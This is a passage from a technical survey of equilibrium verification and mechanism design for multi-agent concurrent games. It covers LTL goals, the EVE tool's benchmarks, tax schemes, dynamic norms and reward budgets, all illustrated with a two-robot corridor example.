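Equilibrium rules out the most runs when an agent can achieve its goal without help, because the others cannot punish it and every equilibrium run must satisfy that goal. Gao and colleagues give an example with three programs that pass a token round a ring. Only the program with the token may enter a shared region, and it may stay there for ever, which would keep the others out. Each program's goal is to be without the token infinitely often. It can achieve this alone by leaving the region and passing the token on, so no program keeps the token for ever in any equilibrium run.

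But the designers of the ring also wrote the programs' goals, which gave each program an incentive to release the shared resource. Each robot in the corridor has the goal of keeping the resource for itself. A principal who can't rewrite the agents' goals can't count on equilibrium to make them release it.

### Why the problem is so hard

Model checking an LTL formula φ is PSPACE-complete. The problem is in PSPACE because an algorithm can guess a path that violates φ one step at a time, storing only the current states of the game and of a nondeterministic automaton for ¬φ. The automaton may have exponentially many states, but each can be written in a polynomial number of bits.

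A punishment must work against everything the deviator might do, so the algorithm has to solve a game, which requires deterministic automata with a doubly exponential number of states. For a goal of length n, the states of the parity automaton can also be labelled with about 2ⁿ different numbers. Solving a parity game with N states and k different numbers takes time roughly Nᵏ. With N at 2 to the power 2ⁿ and k at 2ⁿ, that is about 2 to the power 2²ⁿ, which is still doubly exponential. Trying every set of winners multiplies the time by a factor exponential in the number of agents. If the goals are fixed, the time grows only polynomially with the number of states in the original game.

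No algorithm can avoid the doubly exponential worst case. Suppose agent 1 has the goal φ and agent 2 has the goal ¬φ. If an equilibrium run satisfies φ, then agent 2 has no strategy that would produce ¬φ against agent 1's strategy, so agent 1's strategy guarantees φ. Conversely, if agent 1 has a strategy that guarantees φ, it is part of an equilibrium. Asking whether some equilibrium satisfies φ in this game is therefore the ordinary synthesis problem for φ, which is 2EXPTIME-complete. Fisman and colleagues also derive the hardness of rational synthesis from ordinary synthesis, but their one-line proof gives the environment the goal "true" instead of ¬φ. Any behaviour would then be an equilibrium, and the question would only be whether some run satisfies φ.

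The principal's formula takes less computation to handle than the agents' goals, because no agent plays for or against it and the algorithm uses it only in the final search for a path, where a nondeterministic automaton is enough. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar result for games in which the agents take turns and the input describes each agent's preferences directly as a deterministic parity automaton. In these games, deciding whether some equilibrium run satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete. The earlier upper bound for deciding whether an equilibrium exists was doubly exponential.

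### The EVE tool

Gutierrez and colleagues implemented their algorithm in a tool called EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment). The user gives each agent an LTL goal and describes the agent as a module that controls some true-or-false variables. A module consists of guarded commands, each with a condition and a change that the agent may make to the variables when the condition holds. EVE translates the goals into nondeterministic Büchi automata and then into deterministic parity automata, and passes the punishment games to an existing solver for parity games. It can check whether an equilibrium exists, answer the "some" and "every" questions, and construct the strategies.

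The developers compared EVE with two other tools. PRALINE computes Nash equilibria but does not accept LTL goals, so they included the time needed to translate the goals in its running time. MCMAS checks formulas of strategy logic, a language that can express "there is a Nash equilibrium", but handles only strategies without memory. One benchmark models servers that alternate between serving clients and exchanging updates ("gossiping"). Another models a voting protocol that controls access to replicated data. The table gives some of the running times in seconds, with a limit of 7,200.

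| Benchmark and question | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip, 4 servers: does an equilibrium exist? | 0.42 | 0.76 | 761 |
| Gossip, 4 servers: "some" | 3.5 | 548 | 3,258 |
| Gossip, 6 servers: does an equilibrium exist? | 17 | 255 | over limit |
| Gossip, 6 servers: "some" | 634 | over limit | over limit |
| Voting, 5 agents: "every" | 2.9 | 1,555 | over limit |
| Voting, 8 agents: "every" | 747 | over limit | over limit |

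EVE's lead on the "some" and "every" questions is partly due to the set-up. The other tools can't answer these questions directly, so the developers added two agents to the game. One wants φ to hold or the two to make the same choice, and the other wants φ to hold or the two to make different choices. If φ fails, one of them always has a reason to change its choice, so the new game has an equilibrium exactly when φ holds on some equilibrium run of the original. This method is correct, but it gives the other tools a larger game to solve. The rows on whether an equilibrium exists are a fairer comparison. EVE is still ahead there, though MCMAS was the fastest on the smallest games.

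The benchmarks are better evidence of speed than of the value of rational verification. For example, EVE verified that on every equilibrium run of the gossip game, at least one server serves clients infinitely often. But in the model, servers that gossip together must all return to serving in the next round, so the property holds on every run, and ordinary model checking would have been enough to verify it.

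In a third experiment, which is closer to the corridor, two robots start in opposite corners of a grid with random obstacles, and each wants to reach the corner where the other began. The principal wants them never to occupy the same square. On 8-by-8 grids, EVE took 121 seconds on average to decide whether some equilibrium run is safe. On 9-by-9 grids it took 6,003 seconds, although the average number of states grew only from 491 to 564. The safety formula compares the robots' positions bit by bit, and it is longer for the larger grid because each coordinate needs a fourth bit. Most of the extra time went into building a deterministic automaton for this longer formula. Because the formula is the principal's, a nondeterministic automaton could in theory save much of that time.

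### Seeing actions or only states

In EVE's model, each agent sees all the others' past actions. In many other models, including PRALINE's, agents see only the sequence of states. This difference matters because agents can punish a deviator only if they know who it is.

In the corridor it makes no difference, since each joint action leads to a different state. More generally, it makes no difference with two agents whose goals concern states, because each knows that any unexpected move must be the other's. With three agents it can determine whether an equilibrium exists, as in a game that Gutierrez and colleagues use to test EVE. In the first round, agents 1 and 2 each choose the letter a or b. If they choose the same letter, the game stays forever in a state where only agent 3 achieves its goal. If they choose different letters, there is a second round, in which agent 3 picks one of the other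 two and tries to match that agent's new letter. Only agent 3 achieves its goal if it succeeds, and only the agent it picked does if it fails.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 have agreed to choose the same letter, and agent 1 deviates. Agent 3 can punish agent 1 by picking agent 2, who cooperates by choosing the letter agent 3 expects. If agent 2 deviates, agent 3 picks agent 1 instead. These threats sustain an equilibrium only if the agents know who deviated. They can tell from the state only that the letters differed. When agents see only states, the game has no equilibrium.

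In a second version of the game, the second round can begin in either of two copies of the same state, and which copy is reached shows who deviated. Agents who see only states now have an equilibrium again. Yet the two versions are bisimilar, meaning each can match every step of the other and their labels always agree. Bisimilar models satisfy the same LTL formulas, and engineers routinely replace a large model with a smaller bisimilar one before checking it. If strategies depend only on states, this replacement can change the answer to a question about equilibria. Gutierrez and colleagues prevent this by letting strategies depend on actions.

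On enlarged copies of the first version, with up to 50 states, EVE found an equilibrium every time and PRALINE never did. Each result was correct for the strategies that the tool considers. The principal therefore has to know what the real agents can observe. If they can't see one another's actions, EVE may report equilibria that depend on punishments they could not direct at the agent that deviated.

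Algorithms for agents who see only states must account for uncertainty about who deviated. Bhaduri (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, describes the usual construction, the suspect game. After an unexpected step, the suspects are the agents who could have caused it by changing only their own action. Later steps may clear some of them, and the punishment must work against every remaining suspect. The suspect game can be exponentially large in the number of agents. EVE avoids building it because its agents always know who deviated, but EVE may have to repeat its search for exponentially many sets of winners.

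### Results from 2025 and 2026

Simple goals make the problem much easier. Bhaduri considers agents who, like the robots, want to visit certain states infinitely often. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether some equilibrium lets at least a given number of them succeed. If the agents instead want to avoid certain states forever, the problem is NP-complete. In both results, the input size is the size of a table that lists the outcome of every joint action, and this table may grow exponentially with the number of agents. In the corridor, the turn-taking run is an equilibrium in which both robots succeed, but the owner still doesn't know whether they will choose it.

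Guaranteeing a good result in every equilibrium can be far harder than finding one good equilibrium. Bruyère and colleagues consider a designer who wants a strategy for the one agent it controls, while the other agents respond with an equilibrium among themselves. Deciding whether a suitable strategy exists is PSPACE-complete if one good response is enough. If every equilibrium response must be good, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in all cases. Their setting is very general, and an agent may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The problem becomes decidable when each agent has a goal that it either achieves or misses. Once the designer has fixed a finite-state strategy, it is PSPACE-complete to check either whether some equilibrium response is good or whether all of them are, even in the general setting.

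*ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a program that checks which LTL formulas a group of agents can force, whatever the others do. The program does not compute Nash equilibria, but it can do one part of the task, which is to check whether the other agents can punish agent j by forcing ¬γⱼ. It reduces this question to parity games and represents sets of states by compact diagrams instead of listing each state. In the developers' tests, this was much faster than listing the states, and the program outperformed earlier tools.

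All these methods need a complete model of the game. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) use reinforcement learning for games whose rules are unknown and whose runs are finite. They translate each agent's goal into an automaton and reward the agent at the end of a run according to whether the automaton accepts the run. After training, they fix the strategies and search for a deviation that would benefit some agent. A limited search can miss such a deviation, so the evidence that the strategies form an equilibrium is only approximate. The method can support the claim that a formula holds on some equilibrium run by finding such a run, but as Adalat and colleagues acknowledge, it can't prove that none exists. For the same reason, it can't establish that a formula holds on every equilibrium run.

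## What can taxes achieve when agents put their own goals first?

If some equilibrium runs violate the principal's formula, the principal can try to remove them by changing what the agents pay. But Hyland and colleagues assume that each agent wants first to achieve its LTL goal and only then to keep its costs low, so no tax is high enough to make an agent give up its goal.

### Taxes in games of one round

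The assumption that agents put their own goals first goes back to Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues (2013), in *Incentive engineering for Boolean games*. In a Boolean game, unlike an iterated one, each agent sets its true-or-false variables only once. An agent's goal is a propositional formula, which may include variables that other agents control. Each setting of a variable has a cost, and the principal, who knows all the goals and costs, may add a tax to it. Wooldridge and colleagues motivate the assumption with the example of someone whose goal is to stay alive and who would choose survival at any level of taxation.

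In the paper's first example, agent 1 wants q to be true, and agent 2 wants q or r to be true. Agent 2 controls both variables. It incurs a cost of 10 for making q true and no cost for making r true, so it makes only r true, and agent 1 misses its goal. With a tax of 11 on making r true, agent 2 makes q true instead, and both agents achieve their goals. But no tax could induce agent 2 to make both variables false, because it would then miss its own goal.

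Taxes most strongly influence agents that cannot achieve their goals. Suppose agent 1 controls p₁ and wants it to be true, while agent 2 controls p₂ and wants both variables to be false. Agent 1 will make p₁ true, so agent 2 cannot achieve its goal and will choose whichever value of p₂ costs less. If making p₂ true costs 1, a tax of 10 on leaving it false is enough to make agent 2 choose true.

A principal cannot secure an outcome, even with enormous taxes on every alternative, if some agent misses its goal in that outcome and could achieve it by changing its own variables. According to Wooldridge and colleagues, this is the only obstacle to making the outcome one of the game's equilibria. Where this obstacle is absent, no tax has to exceed the cost of the most expensive choice in the game by more than an arbitrarily small amount.

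Implementation in every equilibrium is harder. Suppose agent 1 controls p and agent 2 controls q. Both agents want p and q to have the same value, and the principal wants both variables to be true. There are two equilibria, one with both variables true and one with both false. No tax can remove the second, because an agent that changes its variable alone makes the values differ and so misses its own goal. The corridor example has the same problem, except that threats sustain the unwanted equilibrium there, rather than a simple need to coordinate.

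### The repeated game

Hyland and colleagues carry these preferences over to concurrent games. Let Cᵢ(ρ) be agent i's long-run average cost on the run ρ, and let cᵢ* be the largest cost that agent i can incur in a single round. The agent's utility is

uᵢ(ρ) = 1 + cᵢ* − Cᵢ(ρ) if ρ ⊨ γᵢ, and uᵢ(ρ) = −Cᵢ(ρ) otherwise.

The average cost lies between 0 and cᵢ*, so an agent that achieves its goal has a utility of at least 1, and an agent that misses it has a utility of at most 0. Replacing the 1 with any other positive number would leave the ranking of runs unchanged, so the 1 does not measure how much the goal is worth in money.

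The constant cᵢ* has to cover the taxes as well as the original costs. Hyland and colleagues define it for the game before taxes and don't say that it changes, although in their main example the constant is 2 and the tax is 3. If an agent with the old constant of 2 achieves its goal at an average cost of 4, its utility is 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, which is less than the 0 it would get by missing its goal at no cost. A large enough tax could therefore outweigh the goal, contrary to the assumption that agents put their goals first. Recomputing cᵢ* as the largest cost including tax fixes this. Wooldridge and colleagues do so in the one-round model, and *Endogenous games with goals* (2013), which studies agents that pay one another, also includes taxes in the bonus for achieving a goal. The results below all need the recomputed constant.

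Under a static scheme τ, agent i's tax τᵢ(s, a) depends only on the current state s and the joint action a. In a Boolean game, an agent's tax depends only on its own choices, but here it may depend on everyone's. A dynamic scheme is a finite-state machine like the agents' strategies, except that each internal state prescribes a static scheme for the current round instead of an action. It can therefore tax the same joint action in the same state differently depending on what happened in earlier rounds.

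### Taxes only remove equilibria

Let G be a game with costs, G⁰ the same game without costs, and Gᵀ the game under a tax scheme T. Every equilibrium of Gᵀ is also an equilibrium of G⁰, whatever T is.

To see why, take strategies that are not an equilibrium of G⁰. With no costs, an agent can gain only by achieving a goal it would otherwise miss, so some agent misses its goal and could achieve it by switching strategy. The same switch in Gᵀ raises that agent's utility from at most 0 to at least 1, so the strategies are not an equilibrium of Gᵀ either.

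A tax can still create an equilibrium that the game with its original costs lacked. Wooldridge and colleagues give a game in which agent 1 controls whether p is true. While p is true, one of agents 2 and 3 wants their variables to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them always has reason to switch. Agent 1 has no stake in this and makes p true because it costs less. If the principal taxes making p true enough, agent 1 makes p false, and agents 2 and 3 can then each achieve their goal by making their own variable true. (The paper names the outcome with all three variables false as the equilibrium, but agent 3 would gain by departing from it.) The new equilibrium also exists in the game without costs, so the tax restores an equilibrium that the original costs had removed.

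This gives a complete answer for implementation in some equilibrium. If a scheme makes φ hold on some equilibrium run, that run is also an equilibrium run of G⁰. Conversely, suppose φ holds on an equilibrium run of G⁰. The principal picks a number ĉ at least as large as every cost in the game and sets

τᵢ(s, a) = ĉ − Cᵢ(s, a),

where Cᵢ(s, a) is agent i's original cost for one round. Every agent now pays exactly ĉ in every round, whatever anyone does, so only goals matter, and the equilibria are those of G⁰. The principal can therefore implement φ in some equilibrium exactly when φ holds on some equilibrium run of the game without costs. A static scheme is always enough.

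The question is therefore E-Nash for a game without costs, a problem that Gutierrez and colleagues solve, so it is 2EXPTIME-complete too. The one-round version, by comparison, is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that an NP algorithm could solve if it could get the answer to any NP problem in a single step.

The levelling scheme is more useful as a proof device than as a policy. It taxes agents that behave perfectly as much as those that don't, and it gives them no incentive to choose the good equilibrium. In the corridor, which has no costs to level, the principal needs no tax to implement G ¬c in some equilibrium, because turn-taking is already an equilibrium that satisfies it.

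### Why memory makes taxes stronger

A dynamic tax scheme can implement a goal in every equilibrium even when no static scheme can. Hyland and colleagues prove this with a game with two agents and four states. The game starts in s₀, where agent 1 chooses a or b and agent 2 chooses x or y (the paper uses other letters for agent 2).

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Next state | Labels | Costs to agents 1 and 2 |
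|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | x | s₂ | p | 0 and 0 |
| a | y | s₁ | p, q | 2 and 0 |
| b | x | s₁ | p, q | 0 and 2 |
| b | y | s₃ | q | 2 and 2 |

From s₁, s₂ and s₃, every joint action leads back to s₀ at no cost. Both agents have the goal G F p, so they want to visit s₁ or s₂ infinitely often. The principal's formula is G(p ↔ q), which means that the agents never visit s₂ or s₃. Without taxes, the agents can choose a and x every time, in which case they both achieve their goals at no cost and the principal's formula fails.

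A static tax on that joint action can make it unattractive as a habit, but it cannot penalise a single lapse. Suppose that under some static scheme there is an equilibrium σ whose run satisfies the formula. We can turn σ into an equilibrium whose run violates it:

1. In the first round, the agents choose a and x, which takes them to s₂.
2. In the second round, they choose anything, and the game returns to s₀.
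3. From the third round on, each agent plays its part of σ from the beginning, whatever happened in the first two rounds.

If an agent changes its strategy, the game still returns to s₀ by the third round. From there the other agent plays its part of σ, and the agent that deviated can do no better than before. Its changes in the first two rounds affect neither whether its goal is met nor its average cost, since both are prefix-independent. The new strategies are therefore an equilibrium, and their run visits s₂ once. So any static scheme that leaves a good equilibrium in this game also leaves a bad one.

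The dynamic scheme charges nothing as long as the agents go from s₀ to s₁ each time. After the first visit to s₂ or s₃, it moves permanently to a state in which it taxes both agents 3 every round. One such visit now raises each agent's average cost to at least 3.

Agents would avoid the lapse in this game, although in other games an agent may tolerate a bad run for fear of what the others would do if it deviated. If a pair of strategies produces a run that visits s₂ or s₃, agent 1 can do better by switching to a machine that contains a copy of agent 2's strategy. That strategy is a deterministic machine, so agent 1 can use the copy to predict each move. Agent 1 chooses b when agent 2 is about to choose x, and a when agent 2 is about to choose y. Both combinations lead to s₁, so agent 1 achieves its goal, never triggers the tax, and pays at most 2 in every second round, for an average of at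 most 1 instead of at least 3. Agent 2 cannot prevent this with a threat, because agent 1 has an answer to either action. The argument would fail if agent 2 chose at random, because agent 1 could no longer predict its moves.

A good equilibrium also has to exist. If agent 1 always chooses b and agent 2 always chooses x, the run alternates between s₀ and s₁. Agent 1 pays nothing. Agent 2 pays 2 in every second round, but choosing y would not reduce what it pays as long as agent 1 always chooses b. Neither agent can gain by deviating, so this is an equilibrium.

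Hyland and colleagues make the stronger claim that any strategies producing the alternation between s₀ and s₁ are an equilibrium, but this is not always true. Suppose agent 1 always chooses a, and agent 2 always chooses y but would switch to x for good if agent 1 ever chose b in s₁. Agent 1 could then choose b in s₁, keep choosing b, and never pay again. The theorem still holds because it requires only one good equilibrium.

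### Which equilibria can a tax remove?

To characterise what dynamic schemes can do in general, Hyland and colleagues adapt ideas from Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge, in *Characterising the Manipulability of Boolean Games*, a study of how taxes can remove undesirable equilibria from one-round games. They draw a graph in which each node is a choice of one strategy per agent. An arrow for agent i leads from σ to σ′ if three conditions hold:

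- σ′ differs from σ only in agent i's strategy;
- the two produce different runs;
- agent i does not lose its goal, meaning that if it achieves the goal under σ, it also does so under σ′.

An arrow marks a switch that a tax could make worthwhile. No tax can do this if the switch would cause agent i to lose its goal. Nor can a tax do it if the two runs are identical, because the principal sees the agents' actions and not the strategies behind them, so it must tax both runs equally. A deviation graph consists of some of these nodes and arrows. A tax scheme induces the graph if, under that scheme, the graph's arrows are exactly the switches between its nodes that benefit the agent making them.

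A deviation cycle is a path of arrows that ends on the run it started from. It must involve at least two agents, because an agent that made every switch alone would prefer each run to the one before, and so would strictly prefer the first run to itself. Two agents can form a cycle when one wants to match the other and the other wants to differ, since they can take turns improving their own position until they return to where they started.

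Hyland and colleagues prove that a dynamic scheme can remove a finite set X of strategy combinations exactly when there is a finite deviation graph in which every member of X has an outgoing arrow and every cycle involves at least two agents. The simplest failure occurs when a single agent has finitely many possible runs and all of them achieve its goal. Whatever the tax, one of the runs is cheapest, so the principal can't remove them all.

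The proof also shows how to build the tax. For each run in the graph, count the arrows in the longest chain of further switches that agent i could make alone, and call this number dᵢ. The principal raises agent i's average cost on that run by dᵢ(cᵢ* + 1), where cᵢ* is the largest cost before taxes. Each switch along an arrow reduces dᵢ by at least 1 and so saves more than any difference in the original costs could offset. Because no cycle belongs to one agent alone, every chain is finite. The tax machine follows the runs until they differ, and then branches. (The formula in the paper multiplies by ℓᵢ − dᵢ instead, where ℓᵢ is the length of the longest chain. This would charge the agent more for switching, contrary to the paper's own explanation of the idea.)

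The characterisation theorem then says that some dynamic scheme implements φ in every equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold:

1. Some scheme implements φ in some equilibrium.
2. Some scheme removes all the equilibria of G⁰ that violate φ.

The first condition ensures that a good equilibrium exists. To preserve it, the principal equalizes the original costs as before and adds further taxes only to runs that violate φ. The good equilibrium's run satisfies φ, so it incurs none of these further taxes.

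The theorem does not yet provide an algorithm, because the test with deviation graphs applies to finite sets and the set of bad equilibria is usually infinite. In the corridor, for example, the robots may jam any number of times before they start taking turns. Hyland and colleagues suggest limiting the agents to finitely many strategies, such as machines with a bounded number of internal states. Even with three internal states, one robot in the corridor has 3¹² × 2³, or about 4 million, possible machines, counting only those that start in the first state. That makes about 18 trillion pairs, although many of them behave identically.

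No upper bound on the complexity of the unrestricted problem was known when Hyland and colleagues wrote. They show that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in 2EXPTIME and conjecture that it is harder, for two reasons. First, some equilibria may need infinite memory, and even the complexity of deciding whether an equilibrium exists under these preferences was open. Second, a tax scheme might have to deal with an infinite deviation graph, which could also require infinite memory.

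### Taxing the corridor

The obvious tax in the corridor charges each robot t for every jam. One possible run repeats a jam, a delivery by robot 1 and a delivery by robot 2, in that order. Each robot's strategy is to follow this pattern as long as the other does, and to go in every round once the other has departed from it.

Each robot delivers infinitely often and pays t in every third round. If the constant cᵢ* equals t, its utility is 1 + t − t/3. If robot 1 stops going in the jam rounds, robot 2 goes forever, and robot 1 never delivers again. Robot 1 can then avoid all further tax by waiting, which gives it a utility of 0. A higher tax does not make this deviation more attractive, because the utility from deviating stays at 0 while the utility from not deviating rises from 3 at t = 3 to 2,001 at t = 3,000.

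The same holds for every tax scheme, static or dynamic. If either robot deviates in a way that changes the run, it no longer achieves its goal, so the pair of strategies has no outgoing arrow in any deviation graph. The robots jam infinitely often on this run, so no tax, however large, implements G ¬c in every equilibrium, or even the weaker F G ¬c.

If we had kept the constant at 0, its value in the untaxed corridor, the utility of the jamming run would be 1 − t/3. Any tax above 3 would make this negative, and a robot would then give up delivering to save money. We would wrongly conclude that a high enough tax solves the owner's problem.

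The threat is also credible. After robot 1 deviates, robot 2 goes in every round and robot 1 waits. Robot 2 then makes every delivery and never pays for a jam, while robot 1 can't deliver no matter what it does, so neither has a reason to change its strategy.

Taxes still achieve something. Suppose jams recur on a run and robot 1 misses its goal. Under the static charge on jams, robot 1 would do better to wait in every round. It would miss its goal as before, but it takes two robots to jam, so it would pay nothing. Such a run is therefore not an equilibrium run. The same argument applies to robot 2, so the charge implements

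G F c → (G F d₁ ∧ G F d₂)

in every equilibrium. If the robots keep jamming, at least they both keep delivering.

A dynamic scheme can achieve slightly more. Suppose each robot pays 1 in every round after the first jam. A robot that misses its goal would do better to avoid the tax by waiting from the start, so both robots deliver infinitely often on every equilibrium run with a jam. This scheme implements F c → (G F d₁ ∧ G F d₂). The table shows which runs can occur in equilibrium under each scheme.

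| Run | No tax | Static charge on jams | Tax for ever after the first jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | yes | yes | yes |
| Endless jam | yes | no | no |
| One jam, then only robot 2 delivers | yes | yes | no |
| One jam, then turn-taking | yes | yes | yes |
| Jam, d₁, d₂, repeated | yes | yes | yes |

Both taxes influence a robot only when it can behave well without risking its goal. The dynamic tax worked in the four-state game because each agent could reach s₁ whatever the other did. In the corridor, a robot can deliver only when the other waits, so the other can threaten not to wait.

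Hyland and colleagues reverse the roles in their own robot example. Two robots move on a grid, and each robot's goal is never to crash. The principal uses taxes to get them to pick apples and deliver them to a basket. The robots won't trade their goal of avoiding crashes for money, so taxes only have to influence which crash-free run they choose. Hyland and colleagues do not compute a tax for this example, but it suggests that a principal with any say in how the agents are built should put safety into their goals and use taxes to encourage productivity.

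### Forbidding actions instead

In research on multi-agent systems, a norm is a rule about which actions agents may take. *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes two ways of implementing one. Enforcement punishes violations, for example with a fine. Regimentation makes them impossible, as when a computer system lets only authorised users log in. The owner of a corridor may be able to do this by installing a gate. For agents that put their goals first, a fine has the same limits as a tax. Regimentation avoids these limits because it removes options instead of pricing them.

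Norms, like taxes, can depend on history. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, introduced dynamic norms because static norms could not describe rules that change with circumstances. Alechina and colleagues model a norm as a finite-state machine that reads the system's state in each round and outputs a list of forbidden actions, each paired with the agent it is forbidden to. In one of their examples, an agent may not take a certain action once some event has happened twice.

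For the corridor, a norm with two internal states is enough. It switches state every round, forbidding robot 2 to go in the first state and robot 1 to go in the second. The robots can never jam, so G ¬c holds on every run. Each robot can deliver in every second round without the other's cooperation, so threats cannot deter it, and both robots deliver infinitely often on every equilibrium run. The norm thus guarantees G ¬c ∧ G F d₁ ∧ G F d₂ in every equilibrium, which no tax can do.

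No static norm gives both robots this independence. To prevent jams, a static norm must forbid at least one robot from going in s₀. If it forbids robot 2, robot 1 can keep the game in s₀ forever by waiting. Suppose the norm also allows robot 2 to go only after robot 1 has delivered, and allows robot 1 to go in every other state. Robot 1 can threaten to stop permanently if robot 2 ever goes. Robot 2 then has nothing to gain from going, and there is an equilibrium in which it never delivers.

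Regimentation also works in the general case. In *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems*, Perelli (2019) shows that norms can secure a positive answer to every instance of the equilibrium verification problem. He then looks for norms that do so while respecting the costs of implementing them, using procedures that run in doubly to triply exponential time.

Perelli's norms are designed for agents with known goals. Alechina and colleagues drop that requirement, since the designer of an open system often can't know what other people's agents want. They write the principal's objective in ATL* (alternating-time temporal logic), which adds to LTL an operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, meaning that the agents in A have strategies that guarantee φ whatever the others do. The owner of the corridor could ask for

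⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G ¬c ∧ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G F d₁ ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ G F d₂.

Because its set of agents is empty, the first part means that no run contains a jam. The other two parts mean that each robot can keep delivering by its own efforts. The alternating norm satisfies all three. To find norms automatically, Alechina and colleagues treat the norm as an additional player's strategy and search for one that makes the objective true. The search takes (k + 1)-fold exponential time, where k counts the alternations between "some strategy" and "all strategies" in the objective. They expect k to usually be 1 or 2.

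A ban can also prevent things that the principal wants to allow. If a city stops street races by making it impossible for anyone to drive faster than 20 miles per hour, ambulances can't hurry either. Alechina and colleagues recommend adding the old objectives to the new one before computing a norm, so that the norm meets them all. They also study which existing norms to remove to meet a new objective, a problem that is 2EXPTIME-complete.

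In the more recent *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms*, Alechina, Logan and Perelli consider the cost of bans. They point out that enforcement may be uneconomic for the operator, and that compliance may be so expensive that users stay away. They therefore look for the cheapest norm that meets the objective.

*Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer change the game itself by relabelling states, redirecting transitions or adding new states. Its logic can express what agents could achieve after such a change, and an algorithm can check formulas of this logic in polynomial time. In the corridor, the owner might redirect the joint action (go, go) from J to s₀, perhaps with a barrier that closes when two robots approach at once. That would rule out jams and so satisfy G ¬c, but either robot could still block the other's deliveries by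 going in every round.

All these designers know how much an agent loses from each ban. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (Wu, Huang and Wang, 2026) considers agents that know this privately and may exaggerate it. Each agent loses a fixed amount for every action that the law forbids it in some state. In the corridor, suppose the law forbids robot 1 to go in D₁ and robot 2 to go in s₀ and D₂. Jams then never occur, and if the losses per ban are k₁ and k₂, fair compensation is k₁ + 2k₂. To learn these amounts, the designer runs an auction in which the agents report their losses. The rules for choosing the law and the payments make honest reporting each agent's best policy and ensure that no agent expects to lose by taking part. Among all mechanisms with these properties, this one maximises the designer's expected profit, which is the value of the resulting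 system minus the payments. Finding the best law is computationally hard, so Wu and colleagues translate the problem into an integer program, a standard form for which fast solvers exist. However, their agents accept money for any restriction, whereas a robot that puts its deliveries first would not accept any payment for a ban that stopped it from delivering.

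## What can a fixed budget of rewards achieve when agents maximise average payoff?

Taxes fail in the corridor because the robots will not trade deliveries for money, but many agents do make such trades. A courier firm, for example, may let a rival go first if someone pays it for the lost delivery. In *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2019) assume that each agent wants only to maximise its average payoff per round, and ask what a principal can achieve with a limited budget of rewards, a problem they call equilibrium design. The principal takes the game as given and adjusts the payoffs until some or all of the game's equilibrium runs satisfy a formula. In mechanism design, the older field in economics, the designer usually invents the game and cares about the payoffs it produces. In 2024 Gutierrez and colleagues added the agents' welfare to the model.

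### Rewards and the budget

Payoffs in this model depend on states, not actions. Agent i receives an integer wᵢ(s) whenever the game visits state s, and its payoff from a run ρ, written payᵢ(ρ), is the long-run average of these integers. If the run eventually repeats a loop forever, the payoff is the average over that loop.

A reward scheme κ adds a whole number κᵢ(s) ≥ 0 to wᵢ(s) for each agent and state. The scheme is static, and its cost is

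cost(κ) = Σᵢ Σₛ κᵢ(s),

and the principal may use any scheme whose cost is at most the budget β.

This budget limits the sum of the rewards posted on states, not the total that the principal pays over time. A reward of 1 on a state that the game visits every other round uses 1 unit of the budget, but the principal will have paid 500 after a thousand rounds, and the total keeps growing. A large reward on a state that the agents never visit uses up budget even though the principal never pays it. The budget also caps the payout in any single round, because the game visits one state at a time. A principal with a fixed total sum to spend would need a different constraint.

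With unlimited rewards, implementation in some equilibrium would be trivial, because the principal could level all the payoffs, much as the levelling tax does with costs, so that every run would be an equilibrium run. Implementation in every equilibrium is not trivial even then, as the corridor example will show.

### Two robots on a grid

Gutierrez and colleagues illustrate the idea with an endless version of their grid example, in which each move still subtracts 1 from a robot's payoff and each arrival adds 3. One robot shuttles between the corners (0,0) and (2,1), and the other between (2,0) and (0,1). The shortest trips take two moves, through either middle square, (1,0) or (1,1), and give a robot −1 and then 2, an average of 1/2 per move.

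In one equilibrium, both robots go through (1,1) on every trip and meet there. The principal now pays the first robot an extra 1 each time it completes a trip through (1,0). Such a trip now brings −1 and then 3, which raises the robot's average from 1/2 to 1. Every other pattern of movement has a lower average, so in every equilibrium the first robot eventually uses only (1,0). A matching reward for the second robot keeps it on (1,1), so the two eventually stop meeting.

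The robots were indifferent between the two routes, so the smallest possible reward is enough to determine which one they take. The example is also easy because neither robot's payoff depends on what the other does, so each looks for its own best loop. In the corridor, by contrast, each robot can ruin the other's payoff, so the principal has to take threats into account.

### Punishment values

A threat is only as strong as the loss it can cause. The punishment value of agent i in state s, written punᵢ(s), is the most that agent i can secure for itself from s once all the others act to hold it down. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games*, define it for deterministic strategies:

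punᵢ(s) = min over σ₋ᵢ of max over σᵢ of payᵢ.

The others commit to their strategies σ₋ᵢ first, and agent i then picks its best reply. Ummels and Wojtczak prove that the others can achieve this minimum with a rule that depends only on the current state, so they need to remember only whom to punish.

Suppose the agents have agreed on a run, and let z be a number. A move on that run, consisting of a state s and a joint action a, is z-secure for agent i if agent i cannot get to a state with a punishment value above z by changing its own action. In symbols, punᵢ(T(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))) ≤ z for every action a′ᵢ of agent i. The theorem behind equilibrium design, as Gutierrez and colleagues state it, then says that a looping run ρ is an equilibrium run exactly when each agent i has a number zᵢ among its punishment values such that

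- every move on ρ is zᵢ-secure for agent i, and
- payᵢ(ρ) ≥ zᵢ.

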